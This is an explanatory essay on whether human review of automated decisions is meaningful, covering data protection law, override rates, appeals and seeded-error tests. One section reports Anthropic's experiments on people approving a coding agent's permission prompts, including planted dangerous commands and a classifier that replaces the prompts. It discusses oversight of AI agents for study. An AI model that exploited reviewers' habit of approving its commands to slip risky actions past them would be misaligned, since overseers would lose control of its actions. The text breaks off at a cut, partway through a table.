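The problem may be the manager's workload more than her training. Suppose she has 600 applications that take five minutes each to read, or 50 hours in total, and her employer gives her ten hours. If she reads the 100 green ones properly, she has 100 minutes left for the other 500, or 12 seconds each. Telling her again to review every candidate wouldn't give her more time.

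Her employer has two lawful options under the ICO's approach. It can arrange meaningful review of every candidate, which in this example takes another 40 hours, or it can acknowledge that software rejects the low scorers and apply the safeguards. If 25 of the 500 contest their rejection and each review takes 20 minutes, the total is a little over eight hours. The employer must also explain the decisions to candidates and meet the stricter conditions if the tool uses sensitive data. For an employer that can't staff a full review, automating openly may be cheaper and fairer than pretending that a manager decided, because rejected candidates would at least know that they could ask for a person to review the decision.

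Many organizations may be misdescribing their systems in this way. In 2024 only 1% of UK businesses that handled digitized personal data reported using automated decision-making. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, notes that many organizations instead describe their systems as decision support. It also cites a government study in which 84% of organizations using AI said they checked its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. These figures are self-reported, and the employers in the recruitment study had also believed that their managers were deciding.

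### The SCHUFA judgment and the Uber drivers

A reviewer can also lose her role in a decision because another company has effectively made it before the file reaches her. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, supplies lenders with scores it calculates to predict whether people will pay their debts. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing such a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Rijo explains that this brought credit bureaus as well as lenders under Article 22.

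The court was worried that if only the bank's final step counted, an applicant might have no effective way to challenge the score that had decided the outcome, because the bank wouldn't know how the bureau had calculated it. The judgment gives no percentage or other measure of strong reliance. But under it, a company that sells scores can't assume that Article 22 matters only to its customers, because its own legal position depends on how much their staff rely on the scores.

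The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a human review more directly in April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud, and the drivers argued that software had made the decisions. Uber replied that employees in Kraków had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that the employees' involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber hadn't shown what qualifications and knowledge those employees had, and none of them had heard the drivers' side. An employer that relies on human review should therefore expect to produce evidence about its reviewers, because saying that somebody looked at the file may not be enough.

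In a later case against Uber, the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 in August 2026 for account decisions that nobody had reviewed. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low, according to EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has stopped the violations but has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

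The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed the decisions first (Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026)). But adding a reviewer who approves each deactivation without reading it wouldn't solve the problem, because Uber would be back in the position it was in when it lost in Amsterdam.

### The EU AI Act and California

The EU's AI Act uses similar words for a different purpose. A meaningful human review can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the AI Act attaches a duty of human oversight to the use of high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess benefit claims, and adding a reviewer generally doesn't remove that duty.

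Article 14 of the Act requires whoever builds the system to design it so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A company could buy a system with an excellent override function and still break Article 26 by assigning oversight to someone who isn't allowed to use that function.

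The Act sets no general staffing ratio and specifies a number of reviewers in only one situation. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that summer postponed them. They now start on December 2, 2027, for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

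California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which happens when a business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyze it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. Businesses that use this technology must comply with their duties from January 1, 2027. California's definition resembles the ICO's criteria, and the requirement to analyze other relevant information makes it harder for a reviewer who reads only a score to count as involved.

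### Time, caseload, targets and penalties

Competence and authority describe the reviewer more than her working conditions. Most of the tests have little to offer on the pressures that turn an approval into a formality:

| Test | Time per decision | Caseload | Output targets | Penalties for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European guidelines on Article 22 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
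| UK Article 22A | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| ICO draft criteria | Review before the decision applies, but no duration | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| ICO guidance on AI | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing specific | Reviewers must be confident they won't be penalized |
| ICO audit toolkit | "Appropriate time" | "Manageable" | Nothing | Nothing specific, but reviewers should be independent |
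| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Only "necessary support" | Only "necessary support" | Nothing | Nothing |
| California | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The most useful entry on workload is in the ICO's *Human review*, part of its toolkit for auditing AI. It tells organizations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough resources to spend appropriate time on their tasks. However, the toolkit lists this as a way to meet the regulator's expectations, not as a separate legal limit, and an employer can dispute what "manageable" means.

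According to the legal blog Data Protection Report, the ICO's 2019 post advised that reviewers need the authority to override the system and confidence that their employer won't penalize them for using it. The ICO's guidance on AI repeats this and adds that policies and training can't create such confidence without a supportive culture. It also tells organizations to give staff suitable "incentives" to override the system when someone challenges an automated decision, whereas an employer that ranks those staff by cases closed gives them an incentive not to.

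None of the tests mentions output targets directly, so it is unclear how they would apply to the last version of Marta's job, in which she was free to refuse a doubtful dose but feared losing shifts. A benefits reviewer in her position could appear to meet all five of the ICO's draft criteria. The best argument that she doesn't meet them is that "discretion" means a free choice, and she doesn't have one if her employer punishes her for one of the two answers. The ICO's advice on penalties supports that reading, but it predates Article 22A and isn't among the draft's criteria. The ICO could remove the doubt by adding that advice to the final version.

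### Whether authority without time can be enough

An employer could argue that a reviewer's decision counts as human once she has the power and training to change the result. No test in the table sets a minimum number of minutes, and lawmakers can set a numerical limit when they want one, as US regulators did when they limited cytology screeners to 100 slides a day. A fixed minimum would also be too long for some cases and too short for others. An HR manager may need only a minute to compare a lateness warning with the clocking-in record, while a disability claim could take hours. Reviewers could also meet the minimum by leaving files open on their screens.

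These are good arguments against a universal minimum, but they don't show that authority is enough. Under the ICO's draft, the reviewer must also assess each decision and take the relevant data into account. If a claim takes 12 minutes to check and she has three, she can't do that for every claim, whatever her authority, and her competence doesn't help much either. The manager had the authority to advance any of the red candidates, but the ICO still classed their rejections as automated. Similarly, the US judge in the Cigna case refused to accept that a doctor's click was enough under the insurer's plan terms.

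The employer has a stronger argument, which is that the quality of a review is hard to prove. A regulator can't tell from a signature how carefully someone read a file, and a fast reviewer may have had an easy one. Under the ICO's guidance on AI, decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed them. But a reviewer may agree often because the system is usually right. Without a time standard, the law will probably catch reviewers who only glance at files but miss many who do half of a proper check.

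Staffing records could narrow that gap. When the benefits office had ten reviewers and 1,200 drafts a day, they had time for only 300 checks of 12 minutes each. A regulator could conclude from those figures alone that at least some of the 1,200 drafts hadn't had a full check. The office would have to show that a meaningful review takes much less than 12 minutes, hire more reviewers, or treat the decisions it can't review as solely automated.

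## What an override rate can and cannot show

A regulator who doubts that the benefits office's reviewers read their drafts can count how often they disagree with the program. This gives the override rate, the share of items on which reviewers reject or change what was proposed. UK data protection guidance already treats routine agreement as a warning sign. But reviewers may agree because the drafts are good or because they have stopped looking, and the rate is the same either way:

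r = pd + (1 − p)f

Here r is the override rate, p is the share of items that are defective, d is the catch rate and f is the share of good items that the reviewer wrongly refuses. The first term counts correct refusals and the second counts false ones. Three very different reviewers can all have a rate of 3%:

| Reviewer | Defective items (p) | Catch rate (d) | Good items refused (f) | Override rate (r) | Bad items approved per 1,000 |
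|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 3% | 100% | 0% | 3% | 0 |
| Misses most defects | 20% | 15% | 0% | 3% | 170 |
| Refuses at random | 20% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 194 |

The override rate sets an upper limit on the share of defects that reviewers catch. They can't catch more defects than the items they refuse, so if they refuse a share r of all items and a share p are defective, they catch at most r ÷ p of the defects. Poland's job counsellors changed 0.58% of the profiles their software produced. If at least 5% of those profiles were wrong, the counsellors corrected at most 12% of the errors. An employer needs a separate estimate of p to calculate this limit.

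### Commands and plans in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts for single actions. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

Anthropic attributes the 97% approval rate to habit, though it accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If one command in 100 is dangerous, a user who refuses every dangerous command and no others approves 99%, so a 97% approval rate isn't by itself evidence of carelessness. Anthropic has better evidence from a separate experiment, in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands it planted.

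People may also be better at judging plans than commands. A user knows what she wants built and can often see when a plan doesn't match it, but to judge a command she has to work out its effects on a computer system, perhaps after judging dozens of others that day. Users may also reject a plan simply to ask for a change. Plans probably contain more to object to, so the 39% doesn't prove that users read them more carefully. But it is evidence against the idea that people approve whatever the agent shows them, unless those who ask for plans are unusually careful.

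The 97% also leaves out every action that never reached a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule letting some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. Users can also interrupt the agent while it works instead of refusing a prompt. In an earlier Anthropic study reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of its work steps, compared with 5% for new users. A count of refused prompts would miss those interruptions.

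Anthropic has an interest in how people read these figures. It published them while announcing that an automated check would replace the prompts by default on most of its plans, and it says business customers who use the check ship about 25% more pull requests. Willison (2026), an independent developer, commented on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He agrees that constant requests for confirmation don't keep people safe, but asks for more independent evidence for Anthropic's claim to have blocked attacks hidden in web pages and files. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

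### How the items change the rate

In hospital software, overriding usually means dismissing a warning, so a high rate is the worrying sign there. Doctors dismiss some kinds of drug alert more than 90% of the time, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how false alarms can make this a habit. But the doctors may also be right to dismiss them. At a medical center described in *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025), a later review found 92% of alerts clinically insignificant, so a doctor there could have dismissed nine in ten without making a mistake.

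An override rate can depend more on the patients than on the reviewers. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined an alert about patients whose genes affect how they process common painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. The rate was 4% in emergency care and 52% in family and internal medicine. This gap may reflect patients' medical histories rather than clinicians' diligence. Clinicians overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken this type of painkiller before and about 4% of the rest, and family doctors may see more patients who have already tolerated the drug.

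An override does not always mean disagreement, either. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts recommending blood pressure treatment for people with kidney disease. In 650 of those cases, they selected the reason that they would first repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Some may have picked whichever reason closed the window fastest, so the hospital would have to check whether they did what they said.

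An organization can also change its rate by changing which items it sends for review. Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the standard Medicare program, require doctors to get approval in advance for some kinds of care. The insurer's denial rate is its override rate on doctors' requests. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from a health policy research group, gives figures from which the last column follows:

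| Insurer | Requests per 100 members | Share denied | Denials per 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | 100 | 12.8% | 13 |
| Humana | 220 | 5.8% | 13 |
| Elevance | 300 | 4.2% | 13 |
| Centene | 290 | 12.3% | 36 |

UnitedHealth and Elevance denied about the same number of requests per member, but UnitedHealth's denial rate was three times as high because Elevance had about three times as many requests per member. The benefits office could likewise halve its override rate by adding 1,200 flawless routine drafts to the 1,200 its reviewers already check.

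### Comparing reviewers who get the same cases

If an employer assigns items at random, each reviewer gets about the same share of defective ones, so a difference in override rates must come from the reviewers. But reviewers with equal rates can still differ in skill. Suppose 10% of drafts are defective. One reviewer catches 80% of them and wrongly refuses 2% of the good ones, while another catches 26% and wrongly refuses 8%. Both override 9.8% of drafts.

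Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found this pattern among bail judges in a large US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again and recommended release or detention, and the judge decided. According to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, so they were not simply approving whatever the algorithm recommended.

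It was harder to establish whether the overrides were good decisions, because no one can observe whether a detained defendant would have missed court or committed a new offence if released. The court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, which let the researchers estimate how the algorithm would have done if it had released the same share of defendants as each judge. Holding that share fixed matters because a judge who prefers to release more people isn't necessarily worse at predicting who will miss court or commit a new offence.

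On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the algorithm. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% beat it, apparently because they made better use of information it didn't have. Yet the skilled and unskilled judges overrode it at similar rates, so a court that looked only at override rates couldn't have told them apart.

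A randomized trial of another bail algorithm also had discouraging results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report in *Man and Machine* that judges who saw the algorithm's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but made errors about as often as judges who didn't see them. Frequent disagreement is therefore poor evidence that human review improves decisions.

Changes in an override rate over time can reveal more than its level. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote and returned to normal soon after, while misconduct barely changed. The return to normal suggests that the judges were responding to public scrutiny rather than learning to trust the algorithm. Agreeing with an algorithm can also protect reviewers from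 blame. Albright, an economist, found that recommendations of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases, which fits the idea that judges expect less blame for a mistake if they followed the algorithm's recommendation.

The benefits office could apply the same method to workload. If its reviewers refuse 10% of drafts in a quiet month and 4% after their caseload doubles, while the program and the mix of claims stay the same, they are probably missing more errors. The office would need a record of what the program proposed before anyone edited it. Records of how long each review took would also help it identify approvals that were too fast for a proper check.

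The office can best estimate the catch rate by having someone independent recheck both refused and approved drafts. Suppose reviewers refuse 98 of 1,000 drafts, and the recheck finds that 80 of those refusals were right. If a random sample shows that about 2% of the 902 approved drafts were bad, roughly 18 bad drafts got through, and the catch rate is about 82% (80 ÷ (80 + 18)). The estimate is unreliable if the sample is small. In a sample of 100 approved drafts, finding one bad draft would put the catch rate at about 90%, but finding four would put it below 70%.

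### How often appeals reverse a decision

Appeals recheck decisions without the office having to draw a sample, but the people affected choose which decisions to appeal. In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, 7.7% of the total. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those they reconsidered. The newest figures, in KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), cover non-urgent requests to the largest insurers in 2025. Those insurers denied 12% of the requests and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed.

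Appeals reversed about 380,000 denials in 2024, or 9% of all denials, and nobody reconsidered the great majority of the rest, so the override rate doesn't show that four in five of all denials were wrong. As with content moderation, people mostly appeal the decisions they think are wrong, and patients may also need a helpful doctor and the energy to pursue the case. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake, because the appeal may have supplied a missing document.

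Reviewing a random sample of denials avoids the bias that comes from looking only at those people chose to appeal. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) used expert reviews of denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019 to estimate that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In 2014–2016, insurers had reversed about 75% of the denials that people appealed. The years and the tests differ, but the gap is too large to ignore. Even at the 13% rate, insurers still wrongly denied about 1,600 requests in that week alone.

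Sometimes the reversal rate is alarming even with this bias. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) looked at requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Insurers denied 12% of the requests, people appealed 18% of the denials, and insurers reversed 95% of the denials appealed. So at least 17% of all the denials would have been reversed on appeal, even if every denial that nobody appealed was correct.

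A low reversal rate is harder to interpret, because the second reviewer may defer to the first. HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports that insurers' reversal rates for inpatient rehabilitation ranged from 14% to 86%. The insurer at 14% might have made better first decisions or handled appeals worse. Reversal rates may also depend on the appeal procedure. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which gives the insurer a reason to review the appeal carefully. Insurers running plans for Medicaid, the program for people on low incomes, face no automatic outside medical review, and they reversed 47% of appealed denials in 2025. KFF cites this difference in procedure as a possible explanation for the gap between the two programs'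 reversal rates.

Appeals also expose only false refusals, since a patient won't contest an approval she didn't deserve. In work such as aircraft certification or patent examination, where pressure produces false approvals, an employer can't rely on the applicant to report the mistake.

### Why a minimum override rate would backfire

A rule requiring reviewers to refuse some minimum share of items is a quota, and reviewers can meet it without reading anything. A regulator might still want such a rule because it is easy to check and might make refusing feel normal in an office where everyone expects approval.

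Suppose the benefits office must refuse 10% of its 1,200 daily drafts, and only 3% are bad. Reviewers who make no mistakes would refuse the 36 bad drafts and then have to refuse 84 good ones. At 40 minutes per refusal, those 84 would waste 56 hours a day. Reviewers who refused every tenth draft unread would also comply, but would catch only about four of the 36. If the program got worse and 20% of its drafts were bad, the office could meet the requirement by refusing 120 of the 240 bad drafts and approving the other 120.

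There is also little reason to expect forced overrides to be good ones. Most of the bail judges made worse decisions when they overrode the algorithm, and Angelova and colleagues cite earlier research in which hiring managers with high override rates made worse hires. The skilled tenth of judges show that discretion can be valuable, but a minimum override rate would push everyone to use it more, including those who use it badly.

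A very low override rate is still a good reason to look closer. If a reviewer approves 5,000 drafts in a row, the office should have someone recheck a random sample. It shouldn't penalize her for the rate itself, because she was right to approve the drafts if they were sound.

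## Seeded errors as a test of whether reviewers catch problems

A seeded error is a known defect that an organization places among real items to see whether the reviewer catches it. Because the organization knows the right answer, the share of seeds that reviewers refuse is a direct estimate of their catch rate, which an override rate can't provide. When bad drafts are rare, seeding is also faster than rechecking a random sample of approved drafts. Suppose 1% of the benefits office's drafts are bad and its reviewers miss a fifth of them. A checker would then have to reread about 500 approved drafts to find one mistake.

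Seeds also help the office interpret its override rate. If it plants some drafts that it knows to be sound, it can measure false refusals too, and then rearrange the formula for the override rate to estimate the share of real drafts that are defective:

p = (r − f) ÷ (d − f)

Suppose reviewers refuse 6% of real drafts (r), catch 50% of seeded errors (d) and wrongly refuse 1% of sound drafts (f). Then about 10% of real drafts are defective, since (r − f) ÷ (d − f) = 0.05 ÷ 0.49, and reviewers miss about half of those. This estimate is reliable only if the seeded errors are about as hard to spot as real defects.

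### Planting a defect without doing harm

To test whether Marta catches errors, the hospital could take overdoses and drug interactions from its old incident reports and write them into prescriptions for invented patients with complete charts. The software would add these to her queue at unpredictable times and record her decisions. Whatever she decided, it would have to cancel each prescription before anyone could dispense the drug. If she puts one on hold, the software should tell her at once that it is a test, so that she doesn't waste time phoning a doctor about it.

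Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, also added planted cases to real work, at a hospital's breast screening service. Over nine months, they mixed 100 old mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. They gave the mammograms invented names and record numbers and kept the results out of the official records. They told a radiologist that a case was planted only if she tried to file an abnormal report. All 14 had agreed in writing to take part, and none reported recognizing a planted case.

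### Anthropic's dangerous commands

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest test of this kind on people supervising a coding agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

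The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. With a sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11.5% to 15.7%. Anthropic's classifier, the automated check that it offers in place of the prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The company's figures imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
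| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have made a poor backup for the classifier. They caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, so using both checks would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Part of that drop may reflect differences between testers, since people who click through prompts quickly reach their fiftieth sooner. Habit can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

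The testers had little reason to protect the code, which belonged to a test environment rather than their own project. A developer who could lose her own database might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated often try harder, so the result could be wrong in either direction. The experiment also covered only one kind of decision, and each tester saw only one seeded error, which is too few to compare testers with each other.

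Anthropic was also promoting the classifier when it published these results, and it gave no false-refusal rates from the experiment. Those rates matter because a classifier that blocked every command would have caught all the dangerous ones. Anthropic's earlier tests, in which the automated approver stopped 0.4% of ordinary actions, suggest that this classifier doesn't block everything. Willison points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

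The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these weaknesses probably wouldn't reverse it for prompts of this kind. But 13.6% is a poor estimate of what pharmacists or benefits reviewers would catch, so their employers would have to run their own tests.

### False weapons in real luggage

Airports have used seeded errors for many years. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's real bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was a projection. If it was, she has to examine the bag again without the false image, because the bag could also contain a real weapon.

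Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed nearly 1.2 million of these projections, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners who did better on the projections also did better on the covert tests, so the projection scores were a useful measure. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they caught of the projections. A screener who catches 90% of seeds may therefore catch fewer than 90% of real items.

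The projections test only how well a screener reads an X-ray image, whereas a covert test can also show whether her colleagues search a suspicious bag properly. At the airport in this study, the system gave no usable false-alarm rate because it counted mistaken rejections together with the many that screeners make for ordinary reasons, such as a large bottle of liquid.

### Checking cytology slides again

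Cytology laboratories more often look for real mistakes by screening slides a second time. Laboratories in Wales took a quick second look, with a recommended time of 60 seconds, at every slide that the first screener had judged normal or inadequate. The national program standardized this practice after it began in 1999. According to *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh program, experts preferred the quick look to re-screening 10% of the normal slides at full speed because it was as sensitive in preventing missed abnormalities.

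*Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* describes a laboratory at McGill University where up to 15 cytotechnologists checked 51,792 smears for 45 to 90 seconds each before the full screening. The laboratory used the results to estimate how many abnormal smears each person caught.

A second look at real slides can find a cancer the first screener missed before the patient is wrongly reassured, which a seeded error can't do. But if the second screener misses it too, the laboratory overestimates its catch rate. At least two Welsh laboratories dealt with this by hiding known positive slides among those for rapid review. An employer that uses software to recheck its reviewers' approvals could test the software in the same way.

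### Why rare defects are harder to catch

The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study missed 15 of the 50 planted cancers (30%) during normal work. Nine months after the planting ended, six of them read all 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, in one session of about three hours. They missed an average of 12% of the cancers. Of the 15 cancers missed earlier, seven were found by all six radiologists, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

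Cancer appears in about 0.3% of normal screening mammograms, and the planted cases raised this to only about 1%. Evans and colleagues attribute the extra misses to this rarity, but the radiologists also knew that the long session was a study and that no patient depended on it. Fifty cancers is a small sample, and the 95% interval for the 30% miss rate runs from about 19% to 44%. Even so, the comparison is a reason for caution about announced tests with known answers. Such a test can measure what reviewers are able to catch, but here it would have made their everyday work look much better than it was.

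Laboratory experiments vary how rare targets are while keeping the task the same. In one by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when they appeared in half of the images and 30% when they appeared in 1%. Mitroff and Biggs used data from a smartphone game about airport screening in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

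People who rarely see a target seem to require more evidence before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift toward answering "absent" when targets were rare, but no consistent change in people's ability to tell targets from other items. Smaller studies reported bigger shifts, which may mean that journals favored striking results and that the true effect is smaller.

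Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of a program's errors as the program improves. If the benefits office's error rate falls from 10% to 1% of drafts, and its reviewers' catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, the number of bad drafts that get through still drops from 20 to 4 per 1,000. But the office would be wrong to assume that its reviewers still catch 80% of errors.

### Whether seeding makes reviewers more careful

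If rarity makes people miss defects, adding seeds might help them catch real ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with students who searched for a letter among similar shapes. The students also saw extra images that always contained a target, and were told afterwards where it was. In one experiment, students found 76% of the real targets with these seeds and 68% without them, and false alarms stayed rare.

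The benefit depended on what the researchers seeded. When students had to look for two different letters and every seed contained the same one, they improved only at finding that letter. Eye tracking in a later experiment may explain this, because students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in seeds. If Marta's hospital seeded only overdoses, she might score better on the seeds and catch more overdoses without catching any more drug interactions.

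Chen and Howe (2016) reported less encouraging results in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, which compared two ways of using the same amount of work. In one, two people read every image independently. In the other, one person read each image, and the time saved went to extra images with known targets, which raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of two experiments, seeding increased both correct detections and false alarms but did not make people better at telling targets from harmless shapes. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Their readers were volunteers looking at simple shapes, so the result may not hold for radiologists.

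The effect of feedback also depends on how an employer gives it. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, people who learned the right answer after every item became even more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because the right answer was nearly always that nothing was there. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, students got feedback only on seeds, which made targets seem more common. Seeds helped even without feedback, but they helped more with it, especially for the kind of target seeded less often.

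An employer that only wants to measure its reviewers should therefore plant few seeded errors, as Evans and colleagues did. To raise the catch rate, it has to plant more and watch for false refusals, and it can't expect the higher rate to last if it stops planting them.

### How many seeds it takes

A reviewer who catches ten seeds out of ten hasn't shown that she catches nearly everything. If her true miss rate were 20%, she would still have about an 11% chance of a perfect score (0.8¹⁰). To find the highest miss rate that is reasonably compatible with a perfect score on n seeds, set the chance of that score at 5%:

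(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 3 ÷ n

With no misses in n seeds, the office can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 3/n. Twenty seeds show only that it is below 15%, and it takes 60 to show that it is below 5%. The requirement rises quickly if the reviewer misses any:

| Seeds missed | Seeds needed to show a miss rate below 5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 3 | 153 |

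If the benefits office added seeds equal to 2% of its 1,200 daily drafts, its staff as a whole would see 24 a day and reach 60 on the third day. But a reviewer who checks 20 drafts a day would see a seed about every two and a half days and need roughly seven months to see 60. The 24 seeds would also take 16 hours of reviewers' time a day if each one took the full 40 minutes of a refusal, though much less if the software revealed a seed as soon as someone marked it.

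The airport data also suggest that judging an individual takes many projections. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. Reaching 0.7, which is enough for a first indication, took about 100 projections per screener. Experts recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, and that took an average of 214. In the last six months, scores had risen so high that screeners were hard to tell apart, and reaching 0.8 took 324 projections. About 82% of the screeners hadn't seen that many. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace easy images once the average score approaches 90%.

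### Seeds that reviewers can recognize

A high score means little if reviewers can tell which items are seeds. Some airport screeners say they spot projected threats because the images look artificial. A bomb may appear to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners examine 600 projected threat images and found that the flaws had a modest effect. About one image in six had a flaw, and removing the kind that helped screeners would have raised the airport's miss rate from 11.7% to 12.8%.

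Seeds in written work may be easier to recognize. If a person writes the benefits office's seeds and a program writes the real drafts, reviewers may notice the difference in style before they find the error. The office could instead change one fact in a real draft or reuse the program's past errors. It also has to give invented claimants ordinary reference numbers and believable histories. Reviewers will talk about the seeds they find, so the office should keep replacing them. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study replaced at least 10% of its images every year.

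### Trust and punishment

European rules require extra training for airport screeners whose scores fall below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalize screeners based on their scores. Employers have some reason to do this, because a person who keeps missing bombs shouldn't be screening bags. But a strict rule would punish many good reviewers by chance. If the benefits office disciplined anyone who missed even one of 60 seeds, a reviewer with a true miss rate of 3% would have an 84% chance of being disciplined (1 − 0.97⁶⁰).

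Penalties would also change how reviewers behave. If Marta is penalized more for missing a seeded error than for wrongly holding a good prescription, she will hold more prescriptions, and patients will wait longer. She may also start looking for signs that a prescription is fake instead of checking doses, and colleagues who fear for their jobs will warn each other about the seeded errors they have seen. An employer that scores reviewers on the errors they catch should also score them on the good prescriptions they wrongly hold.

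It should also tell reviewers in advance that it plants seeds and how it will use the results. The test can still be fair if reviewers know about the program, since the radiologists had all agreed to take part and still didn't recognize the planted cases. When most reviewers miss the same seed, the most likely causes are the screen, the training or the time allowed, by the same reasoning as in the NHS substitution test. More training is a sensible first response when one person misses seeds that her colleagues catch.

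Somebody also has to use the results. In May 2016 GAO reported that US airports hadn't sent all of their threat image results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software. The missing data limited the security agency's ability to use the results to improve screeners' training.

### Using seeds to set a workload

An office can find out how many drafts its reviewers can handle by raising the number until the catch rate drops. It should first decide the lowest catch rate it will accept, because managers who see the results first may be tempted to choose a standard that fits the workload they want. It then starts with a light load, raises it in steps and plants the same mix of easy and hard seeds at each step. These invented results are for reviewers with 306 minutes a day for checking:

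| Drafts per reviewer per day | Minutes per draft | Seeds planted | Seeds caught |
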